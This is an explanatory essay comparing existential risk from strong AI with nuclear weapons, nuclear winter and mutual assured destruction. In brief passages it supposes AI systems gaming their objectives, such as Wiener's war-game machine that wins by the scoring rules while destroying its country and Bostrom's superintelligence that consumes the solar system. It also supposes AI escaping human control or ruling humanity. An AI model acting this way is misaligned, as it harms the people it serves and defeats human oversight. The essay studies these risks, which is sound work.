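# Strong artificial intelligence as an existential threat, compared with nuclear weapons and mutual assured destruction

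## The argument and its terms

Strong artificial intelligence, or strong AI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Many AI researchers, philosophers and politicians think it could threaten human survival, and they often compare the danger to that of nuclear weapons. The comparison is natural because nuclear weapons seem to have been the first human invention that could end humanity, yet humanity has survived so far. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that no government wants to start a war that would destroy its own country. Some people conclude that strong AI would be the more alarming of the two, since nobody could deter a machine the way the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other.

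Whether the inference holds depends partly on a handful of terms that writers on the subject use in different ways.

### Existential risk

Most later work builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect (one person, a local group or everyone) and how badly. A danger is "endurable" if its victims could recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it would kill them or cripple them for good. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, which means its bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it more simply as a risk to the entire future of humanity,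 and argues that such risks belong in a class of their own because, on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk is worth an enormous amount.

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) similarly defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord, also a philosopher, names three ways this could happen. Humanity could go extinct, civilisation could collapse everywhere with no way to rebuild it, or people could live on in a permanent dystopia. The two definitions differ on whose future counts, which could matter for AI because a machine that outlived its makers might count as intelligent life from Earth under Bostrom's definition. To avoid this problem, this report defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

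A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, but the survivors could recover. A plague as deadly as the Black Death, which killed a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, would be a global catastrophe if it struck the whole world today. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone would be an existential catastrophe. A nuclear war could be either. Bostrom held that a war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, but that an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have permanently damaged the whole species.

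### Strong AI, AGI and superintelligence

"Strong AI" began as a term in the philosophy of mind. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) used it for the claim that a computer with the right program has a mind and literally understands things. "Weak AI" was the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle rejected strong AI and imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching some of the symbols with others. He gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer is in the same position, so running a program is never enough for understanding.

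The argument about danger depends only on what a machine can do, so "strong AI" here refers to capability. Searle could be right about minds and the danger would be the same, because the man in the room produces the same answers whether or not he understands them. A machine could likewise plan an attack without understanding the plan. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues came to a similar view about definitions in 2023. After comparing nine definitions and case studies, including Searle's, they concluded that a system should be judged by what it can do and need not be conscious.

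Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks about as well as capable humans, but definitions set different standards. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten equally weighted groups of abilities taken from human intelligence testing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require a system to be at least as proficient as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions of this type on the ground that human cognition is not really general. The dispute matters little to the comparison with nuclear weapons, because a system could fail one of the ten groups, such as auditory processing, and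 still be very dangerous.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. "Strong AI" covers both AGI and superintelligence. The term is convenient but can mislead, because some of the arguments about human survival work for superintelligence but look much weaker for a machine only as clever as a good engineer.

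A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. This can happen without anyone building in malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the mathematical objectives developers use in training often capture only part of what they want. For example, a company that wants a helpful and accurate product may train its model to predict the next word in a text. In an extreme case that Bostrom described in 2002, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

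### The four premises

Deterrence means preventing an act by credibly threatening the actor with a loss greater than the gain. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is a standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Humanity has been able to end itself only since it built nuclear weapons.
2. Deterrence has contained that danger.
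3. Strong AI could also end humanity.
4. The conditions that made deterrence work would not hold for strong AI.

Therefore strong AI is an unprecedented threat.

These premises have defenders, though not every defender accepts all of them. Ord writes that humanity now has the capacity to destroy itself for the first time in its history, which is close to premise 1. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a 2025 essay in Time, states premise 2 plainly, crediting MAD, despite its flaws, with having "prevented catastrophic conflict for decades". But the essay also proposes that states could deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage, and this confidence in deterrence departs from the pessimism of premise 4. People who accept premise 4 reason that an AI system may lack what made a hostile government deterrable, such as a known location and something to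 lose.

The argument depends on some premises more than others, and it fails entirely without premise 3. If premise 1 is false because even an all-out nuclear war would leave survivors who could rebuild, strong AI looks more novel, since it might be the first invention that could end humanity. If premise 2 is false and the world escaped nuclear war mainly by luck, the contrast between the bomb and AI shrinks, because deterrence would be a poor safeguard against both. AI would be no safer in that case, but humanity would have lived with an uncontained danger before. If premise 4 is false, strong AI may still be deadly, but governments would have a method for dealing with it that they have practised since the Cold War.

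### What "unprecedented" may mean

The word "unprecedented" in the conclusion is vague. People who call strong AI an unprecedented threat may mean that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a nuclear one. Some people would probably survive a nuclear war, even if civilisation collapsed, whereas a superintelligence with a reason to wipe out humanity could keep looking for the survivors.

They may instead mean that the catastrophe is more probable. Ord thinks that emerging risks, including AI and biotechnology, may pose a much greater danger over the coming century than nuclear war or climate change. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom called nuclear war a mere prelude to the existential risks of the twenty-first century. But he also ranked the sudden ways in which intelligent life on Earth might go extinct, roughly by probability, and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and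 badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He offered the ranking only as a starting point for discussion, but it shows that a person can take AI very seriously and still think nuclear war a more likely cause of such an extinction.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build AGI. Two are familiar from earlier arms races, namely that a rival might pull ahead or that the race might set off a war. The third, which they consider different in kind, is that humanity might lose control of its future to agents far more intelligent than itself. No earlier arms race carried this sort of risk, because a warhead has no goals and cannot act on its own.

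Another claim is that strong AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes uranium or plutonium and large plants that are hard to hide. A trained AI model is software, and anyone who obtains a copy can make more.

A person can accept any one of these four claims and reject the rest. Someone may be sure that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone but also sure that nobody will build one this century, and so consider AI the worse danger and nuclear war the more probable one. Someone else may think AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction but no worse, since extinction is the same whatever causes it. A person can also believe that strong AI is a wholly new kind of danger but easier to contain than nuclear weapons, perhaps because training the most capable models takes advanced chips that few companies can make. Being hard to contain does not make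 a danger new in kind either. An engineered virus, for example, can copy itself and cross borders without having any goals.

The four premises support only some of this. Premise 4 is a claim about containment. The usual reason for it is that an AI system might act on its own goals, which would make it different in kind from nuclear weapons. According to premise 3, strong AI could also end humanity, which ranks it alongside nuclear weapons, not above them. Nothing in the argument shows that an AI catastrophe would be worse or more likely than a nuclear one, so those conclusions need separate evidence.

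### How common the comparison is

For much of the twentieth century, people who feared for humanity's whole future were afraid of nuclear war. Philosophers discussed the subject as "nuclear ethics", and the discussion faded when the Cold War ended, as *The Precipice* recounts. People who worry about AI often use vocabulary inherited from that discussion.

The best-known case is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the San Francisco non-profit published in May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leader of Meta had signed by the day of the announcement. A few signatories had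 a background in nuclear issues, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

The sentence puts AI and nuclear war in the same class of priority but does not compare them further, so a person could sign it while rejecting all four claims about what is unprecedented. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger claim, describing the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the same release, the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce nuclear risks and should make the same effort over AI. He credited cooperation rather than deterrence, which is the explanation in premise 2.

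Scholars also use the comparison, mostly for narrower purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Some study the early years of the atomic bomb, when scientists first argued over secrecy and international control. Others deal with rivalry between states, treaties and inspectorates, or safety rules within a single country, where the comparison is more often with nuclear power stations than with missiles. Many of these works have nothing to do with extinction, so their use of the comparison is not evidence that researchers accept the four premises. The number of works is also not evidence that the comparison is sound, because Hatz included only those that engaged with nuclear history and drew recommendations from it.

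Critics of the comparison point to many differences. AI is software with uses across the whole economy, whereas a nuclear weapon is a physical object with one use. Private companies lead AI development, which moves fast and is hard for outsiders to detect. Governments also lack the shared sense of danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful, because it can show that a policy which worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. Her main example is the proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites. Researchers who examined the proposal found that code is far harder for inspectors to track than uranium, which led several of them to look at controlling the advanced chips that AI systems run on.

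Her point bears on the argument from deterrence, which depends on a difference between the two technologies. The objection that an AI system is nothing like a missile therefore does not refute premise 4 and may support it. To undermine the argument, a critic would have to show that deterrence never kept missiles from being launched, or that an AI system could be deterred.

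## When humanity became able to destroy itself

More than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, and most died out from natural causes. Humanity could always have died out the same way, so existential risk existed before nuclear weapons. Premise 1 claims only that nuclear weapons first enabled humanity to destroy itself. The size of the natural risk still matters because it is the baseline for judging how much a human-made risk would add.

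### The natural rate of extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humanity has survived to set an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction, because there are no past human extinctions to count. If the yearly risk had been high, our ancestors would almost certainly have died out long ago.

If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that people with modern anatomy have existed for about 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000, μt is 13.8, and humanity's chance of lasting until now would have been e^(−13.8), or about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the true yearly risk is almost certainly no higher than 1 in 14,000.

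They also give a less cautious upper limit, the rate at which humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving this long. Since e^(−2.3) is about 0.1, that rate is 2.3 divided by 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same calculation gives 1 in 870,000. These limits are based on how unlikely humanity's survival would have been at a given rate. Estimating how probable the rate itself is requires a further assumption. Even the highest rate they give is only about 0.7% per century.

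Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias the result. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, its scientists will always look back on 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous their world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. If science can arise by chance at any time, allowing for the bias less than doubles the ceilings, because in a very dangerous world the few species that developed science would have done so early and would have a short past to look back on. The bias becomes severe only if science takes a long and nearly fixed time to appear. They find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

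Other evidence is also consistent with the upper limits. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years, and the typical human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years.

The method covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk, so it cannot rule out a high risk from something new. To show how much a new danger could matter, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was between one in three and one in two. If just one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest ceiling for all natural causes combined. But the one in a thousand is an assumption, and if no nuclear war could kill everyone, the 1962 risk of extinction from nuclear war would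 be zero.

### From the first bomb to the hydrogen bomb

Before physicists had built a nuclear bomb, they wondered whether one might kill everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might fuse hydrogen in air and water into helium, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). The fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

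Teller later worked through the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. A nuclear reaction could spread through air, as a fire spreads, only if the hot region gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. They compared gains with losses over a range of temperatures, concentrating on the nitrogen that makes up most of the air and making assumptions that favoured ignition. The losses were always larger, but the physicists were disquieted that the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at very high temperatures. However, a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to heat the air that much, and even then the air's electrons would lose further energy to light. They concluded that a chain reaction in the air was impossible, though they wanted more work done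 because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

The Institute of Physics PAN, in Poland, dates the physicists' written report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere to April 1946, nine months after the first such explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* says that Enrico Fermi's colleagues already knew before the test that it could not set the air alight, and that Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether it would wipe out life on Earth.

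Ord starts the age in which humanity can destroy itself with the Trinity test. The test is a poor date for that ability, because the atmosphere was never going to burn, though it is a sensible date for when scientists first had to check whether their own experiment would end the world. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki three weeks later killed somewhere between 100,000 and 200,000 people, and another few dozen like them would not have endangered the species. Scientists at Los Alamos soon began to ask how many it would take. In March 1947, *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) estimated how many atomic bombs would contaminate the air of the whole planet.

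The hydrogen bomb made the question more pressing. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms such as uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen bomb uses such an explosion to fuse light atoms, which releases far more energy. The United States first tested a hydrogen device in 1952. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), a warning that Albert Einstein had endorsed shortly before he died. Russell wrote the text, according to the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"*, and several leading physicists and chemists also signed it. They spoke as members of a species "whose continued existence is in doubt".

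The manifesto distinguishes a catastrophe from the end of the species, much as writers on existential risk do now. If a war killed everyone in London, New York and Moscow, the world might recover within a few centuries. Radioactive fallout from a large number of hydrogen bombs, however, might end the human race, killing a minority at once and the rest slowly. Russell and Einstein reported that no expert called this outcome certain, but that none could rule it out.

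Fallout now looks like the weaker part of their case. In *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) expect radioactivity to do most of its harm near the targets, though they have not analysed it in detail. They are more worried that smoke would cause famine.

### Sears on security after the bomb

In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, the political scientist Nathan Alexander Sears calls humanity's power to destroy itself a material "revolution" in international politics. The revolution is material because it lies in the physical means of destruction, whatever governments believe about them. A kingdom could once protect its people by being stronger than its neighbours, but no army can protect a country from a disaster that kills everyone. Sears concludes that the old truths about security no longer hold.

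In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposes replacing national security with the protection of humankind as a whole, including later generations. Governments and global institutions would pursue this aim by restraining one another and making societies more resilient. Hobson and Corry (2023), in an article with the same main title, credit him with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk. But they also ask in their subtitle whether such a policy would mean "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". A government that claimed to be acting for the survival of the species could use that claim to justify almost anything, and the people it acted against could appeal to no larger cause.

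That objection applies only to the policy. Someone could agree with Sears's material claim about the weapons and still distrust any institution that offered to save humanity from them. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, raises a more basic difficulty. Governments in the nuclear age have pursued survival by threatening total annihilation, so even this seemingly obvious goal needs defending. Lewis-Jones (2025) builds on Sears in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* and thinks that real security for humanity would probably require abolishing nuclear weapons.

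All of this assumes that humanity can destroy itself. The best evidence on whether nuclear weapons could do that comes from climate research.

### How a nuclear winter would happen

A nuclear winter is a long period of cold and darkness that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union first described it in 1983.

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can start fires kilometres away, and the blast wrecks buildings and starts more fires in the rubble. If the fires merge, they can become a firestorm, in which a column of hot air rises and pulls in wind from every side. This happened at Hiroshima. At Nagasaki the fire covered only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because there was less to burn and because hills shielded parts of the city from the flash, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental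 Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

The smoke then has to reach the stratosphere, which begins between 7 and 20 kilometres up, depending on latitude. Rain removes most smoke from the lower atmosphere within about a week, but the stratosphere has almost no rain, so smoke can stay there for years. Soot can also rise the rest of the way on its own, because it is black and absorbs sunlight, warming the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot with it. After the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020, satellites and other instruments tracked smoke rising from 14 to 30 kilometres in about two months.

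Once in the stratosphere, the soot would spread around the world and dim the sun. In simulations by Robock and colleagues, 150 million tonnes of soot would keep much of the Northern Hemisphere below freezing even in summer, and the climate would take more than a decade to recover. Five million tonnes would cool the world by a little over 1°C on average, making it colder than at any time in recorded history. Less rain would fall, and damage to the ozone layer would let through more ultraviolet light once the smoke cleared.

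Robock's group and several teams of crop modellers estimated that even the five-million-tonne case would cut the world's production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in a single year, four times the largest drop on record. Food stocks and trade could cover most of the first year's loss, but production would stay low for years.

Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after nuclear wars of different sizes. The table gives their results, as reprinted by Robock and colleagues. The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers a war in which weapons strike the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

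| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

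In every row but the first, famine kills at least ten times as many people as the weapons do, and most of the hungry live in countries that nobody attacked.

The last column depends on some strong assumptions. Xia and colleagues suppose that countries stop trading food and have used up their stores, and that half of the crops now fed to livestock go to people instead. They also suppose that each country feeds as many people as it can on a minimum ration and gives the rest nothing. Any surviving trade would save some lives, but people with no food would probably fight for it, which would waste food and kill more of them. The largest war uses 4,400 warheads, while Robock and colleagues count only about 4,000 deployed in the whole world, with thousands more in storage. They describe the scenarios as illustrations.

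### The dispute over soot

The table assumes a given amount of soot, and scientists disagree about whether a war would put that much into the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the smallest war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs. Earlier studies had assumed that five million tonnes of soot reached the upper atmosphere. Reisner's team instead modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke.

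In simulations by Reisner's team, the fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the earlier estimate. But nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather would soon remove it. Only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes rose higher, less than a twentieth of the five million tonnes Robock's group had assumed, and none of the simulations led to a nuclear winter. When Reisner's team put the full five million tonnes into the upper atmosphere, though, their climate model cooled about as much as the earlier ones. The two groups therefore agree fairly well on what soot would do in the stratosphere, but disagree about how much of it the fires would send there.

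Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel, too much wind and too short a run. They said it also left out the heat released when water vapour condenses into cloud, which helps smoke rise. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner's team reported new simulations with different amounts of fuel and defended the wind speed and the length of the run. They accepted that the effect of clouds needed more research. They conceded that their simulated fire had never become a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in the crowded centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

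Later work partly supports both sides. The National Academies committee cites several studies in which condensing water raised smoke by several kilometres, which supports Robock's group on the point that Reisner's team left open. One of them, by Wagman and colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in 2020, found that city fires that lifted smoke only two to four kilometres had almost no effect on the climate, but that the effect grew as the fires became more intense. Robock and colleagues list this study among those with results very similar to their own, which seems fair only for the intense fires.

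Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and Robock has campaigned for a treaty to ban them, so either might be biased. That is a reason to want a third opinion, and in 2020 the US Congress asked the National Academies for one.

The report, published in June 2025, does not settle the disagreement. The committee ran no models of its own and left out radioactive fallout, which it had not been asked to study. It judged climate science fairly solid and the science of urban fires much weaker, because nobody knows well what flammable material a modern city contains or how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. These uncertainties add up from one step to the next, and the committee concluded that nobody can yet calculate precise outcomes for a given war. It recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios and compare results.

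The committee also thought that many older studies had assumed wars too big for today's arsenals. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the last row of the table. The committee expects a country to fire about half its stockpile and keep the rest in reserve.

The dispute matters less for premise 1 than it might seem. Reisner's team studied a war between India and Pakistan fought with a hundred small bombs. A war between the United States and Russia would involve many more and larger weapons, and their cities may burn differently, so the team's reassuring result does not carry over. Even if Robock's group is right about everything, it does not follow that a nuclear war would kill everyone.

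### Billions of deaths and extinction

In the worst scenario in the table, the attacks kill 360 million of the world's 6.7 billion people, and another 5.3 billion starve. That leaves about a billion people, roughly the world's population in 1800.

The deaths would vary widely by country. Robock and colleagues calculate that the United States, Russia and China would each lose more than 90% of their people to hunger. Argentina, Australia and New Zealand would still grow enough food for their current populations, because the surrounding oceans would soften the cold and these countries normally export much of their food. Extinction would require much more. As *Extinction of the human species* (2025) explains, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in every environment where people live and leave the survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

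Xia and colleagues did not model radiation, ultraviolet damage or the loss of imported fuel, fertiliser, seeds and medicine. They also left out the collapse of governments and what Robock and colleagues call "flotillas of hungry people" heading south. Any of these could greatly raise the number of deaths, but it is hard to see how they would wipe out every farming village in Tasmania or the south of Argentina, and nobody has published a convincing account of how they would. Still, no one can rule out extinction from nuclear war, which is close to what Russell wrote in 1955.

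A permanent collapse of civilisation would also be an existential catastrophe, so it matters whether the survivors could rebuild. They would have some advantages over the people of 1800, including libraries, machines to copy and a great deal of metal already mined, but they would have less coal and oil within easy reach. No global industrial civilisation has collapsed before, so there is no record to estimate the odds from.

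The evidence supports only the weaker premise that nuclear weapons gave people the means to kill most of humanity within a few years, with some unknown chance of ending or permanently crippling the species. Nobody has shown that these weapons give humanity the power to end itself at will.

### Objections to the date

Even the weaker premise was not true in 1945, because the United States had only a handful of bombs at the end of that year. The smallest war in the table uses a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs, and the American stockpile did not reach that number until the end of the 1940s. It passed 4,400 in the second half of the 1950s, when many of the weapons were hydrogen bombs. If a date is needed, 1955, the year of the manifesto, is closer than the year of the Trinity test.

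Humanity's power to destroy itself with nuclear weapons was probably greater in the 1980s than it is today, because the world's arsenals have shrunk to less than a sixth of their Cold War peak. Governments could in principle eliminate that power, though people would still know how to build the weapons.

Biological weapons are another way in which humanity might destroy itself, but they do not move the date when this became possible to before the atomic bomb. Japan used plague against Chinese towns during the Second World War, before anyone had an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union later prepared smallpox for use in war, but humanity had already survived both diseases many times. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a natural disease could have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as their highest upper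 limit for natural risk. That limit does not apply to a pathogen designed to spread and kill, because the human record contains nothing like it, but scientists have been able to move genes between organisms only since the 1970s.

The fear of human extinction is much older than nuclear weapons or artificial intelligence. In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan traces it to the Enlightenment. Religious stories about the end of the world had usually given it a purpose, such as a final judgement. Moynihan argues that people did not seriously consider until the eighteenth century that humanity might vanish for no reason and that nothing would replace it. In 1816, when dust and gases from a volcanic eruption had spoiled the summer across Europe, Lord Byron wrote "Darkness". The poem describes something like a nuclear winter, in which the sun goes out, the crops fail and the last people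 starve.

Byron's disaster was natural, and imagining the end of humanity is different from being able to cause it. Winston Churchill's 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" is harder to reconcile with premise 1. Churchill had poison gas and bombers in mind when he declared that mankind could, for the first time, exterminate itself. He was wrong, at least about the weapons that existed then. An intelligent and well-informed person overestimated the worst technology of his day, and people who make the same claim about nuclear weapons or AI could be making the same mistake.

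The fear of losing control to machines is also older than the bomb, so it cannot be just a product of the nuclear age. In 1863, 82 years before Hiroshima, a Christchurch newspaper published "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand. Butler argued that machines were evolving much faster than living things and would one day rule over people as people rule over horses and dogs. He recommended destroying all machines immediately, though it is hard to tell how serious he was.

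I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken German codes in the Second World War, made the argument more precise in a 1965 paper. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people could, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last thing people needed to invent, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He was more hopeful than Butler, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon.

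These warnings came before anyone had the technology to build a dangerous machine. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), imagined a government training a machine to fight a nuclear war by having it play war games. If the rules for scoring the games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country in the process.

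## How mutual assured destruction prevents an attack

Nuclear weapons gave governments the means to kill most of humanity, and according to premise 2, deterrence has stopped governments from using them that way. American strategists took about twenty years to work out the theory behind that premise. Their main finding was that even a large arsenal does not deter an enemy that could destroy it before launch.

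### From Brodie to McNamara

Soon after the Second World War, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, called the atomic bomb a weapon for aggressors. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946) that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. A government that destroyed its enemy's cities and lost its own a few hours later would have gained nothing worth that loss. The main purpose of the American military had been to win wars, and Brodie concluded that from then on it "must be to avert them". The first step was to make sure that the country could retaliate if attacked.

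By the late 1950s both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and many politicians and strategists assumed that the resulting stalemate would last without further effort. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958). The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. Wohlstetter pointed out that the missiles would hit the bombers before they could take off. Even if each bomber had its own base and a shelter that could withstand any explosion unless it was inside the crater, he put the bomber's chance of survival at around one in a million.

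On this view, a country deters an attack by being able to strike back after one. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a force meant to do this. It must operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. Because the odds multiply, a bomber with an 80% chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles has only about a one in three chance of clearing them all.

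In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling compared an unstable balance between two countries to a gunfight in the Old West. Whoever shoots first lives, so each man has a reason to shoot before the other does. If both could be sure of living long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by drawing first. Schelling concluded that a missile that can hit only cities is fairly reassuring, because it can't disarm an enemy, whereas one accurate enough to destroy other missiles tempts its owner to strike first. He also concluded that a country should even want its enemy's weapons to be safe from attack, since an enemy who fears losing them may fire them early.

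Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, made assured destruction US policy. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara (1967) defined it as the ability to do unacceptable damage to any attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike, so that the attacker's society would no longer be viable "in twentieth-century terms". Since the Soviet Union could do the same to the United States, the destruction would have been mutual.

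Officials defined unacceptable damage as the loss of 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, according to the State Department's *102. Editorial Note*, which draws on a book by two of McNamara's former analysts. The analysts calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 37 million people, or 15% of the population, and destroy 59% of industry. Doubling the number to 200 would raise the losses to 21% of the population and 72% of industry, and further warheads would add less and less.

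Mutual assured destruction explains why a country needs weapons that can survive an attack, but it did not determine how many the United States built. That number depended a good deal on politics. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. According to *In the Shadow of MAD* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, William Kaufmann, who advised McNamara, later said that assured destruction was mainly a way to fend off the Air Force.

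### How weapons survive

Large cities cannot be moved or hidden. Leitenberg (2026) observes that the list of targets for assured destruction is therefore more or less constant, and that the result of an attack on them depends on the attacker's arsenal and how much of it an earlier strike has destroyed. Weapons are easier to protect than cities, and the superpowers protected theirs in several ways.

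Silos protect missiles with reinforced concrete deep underground. An attacker might need several missiles to land one close enough to a silo, whereas missing a large city by two or three miles makes little difference if the bomb is big. A missile submarine on patrol can wait out an attack because the enemy does not know where to aim, although Wohlstetter warned that jamming or the destruction of communication centres might keep its crew from receiving an order.

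Dispersal means spreading weapons over many bases so that one bomb cannot destroy many of them. Wohlstetter thought it necessary but far too expensive to rely on. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a $16 million missile could destroy it. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. Keeping bombers in the air was expensive too. Flying hours reported to Congress in 1956 implied that about 4% of American bombers were in the air at any given time, including some with no bombs on board, although many people believed that a third were always aloft and ready to fight.

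Each method has a weakness, so it makes sense to use several. By 1967, according to McNamara, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman silos, 41 submarines with 656 missile launchers and about 600 long-range bombers, roughly 40% of them on high alert. An attacker would have had to defeat all three forces at nearly the same time. More than 2,200 weapons were on alert, and McNamara said that 400 of them would be enough to kill over a third of the Soviet population.

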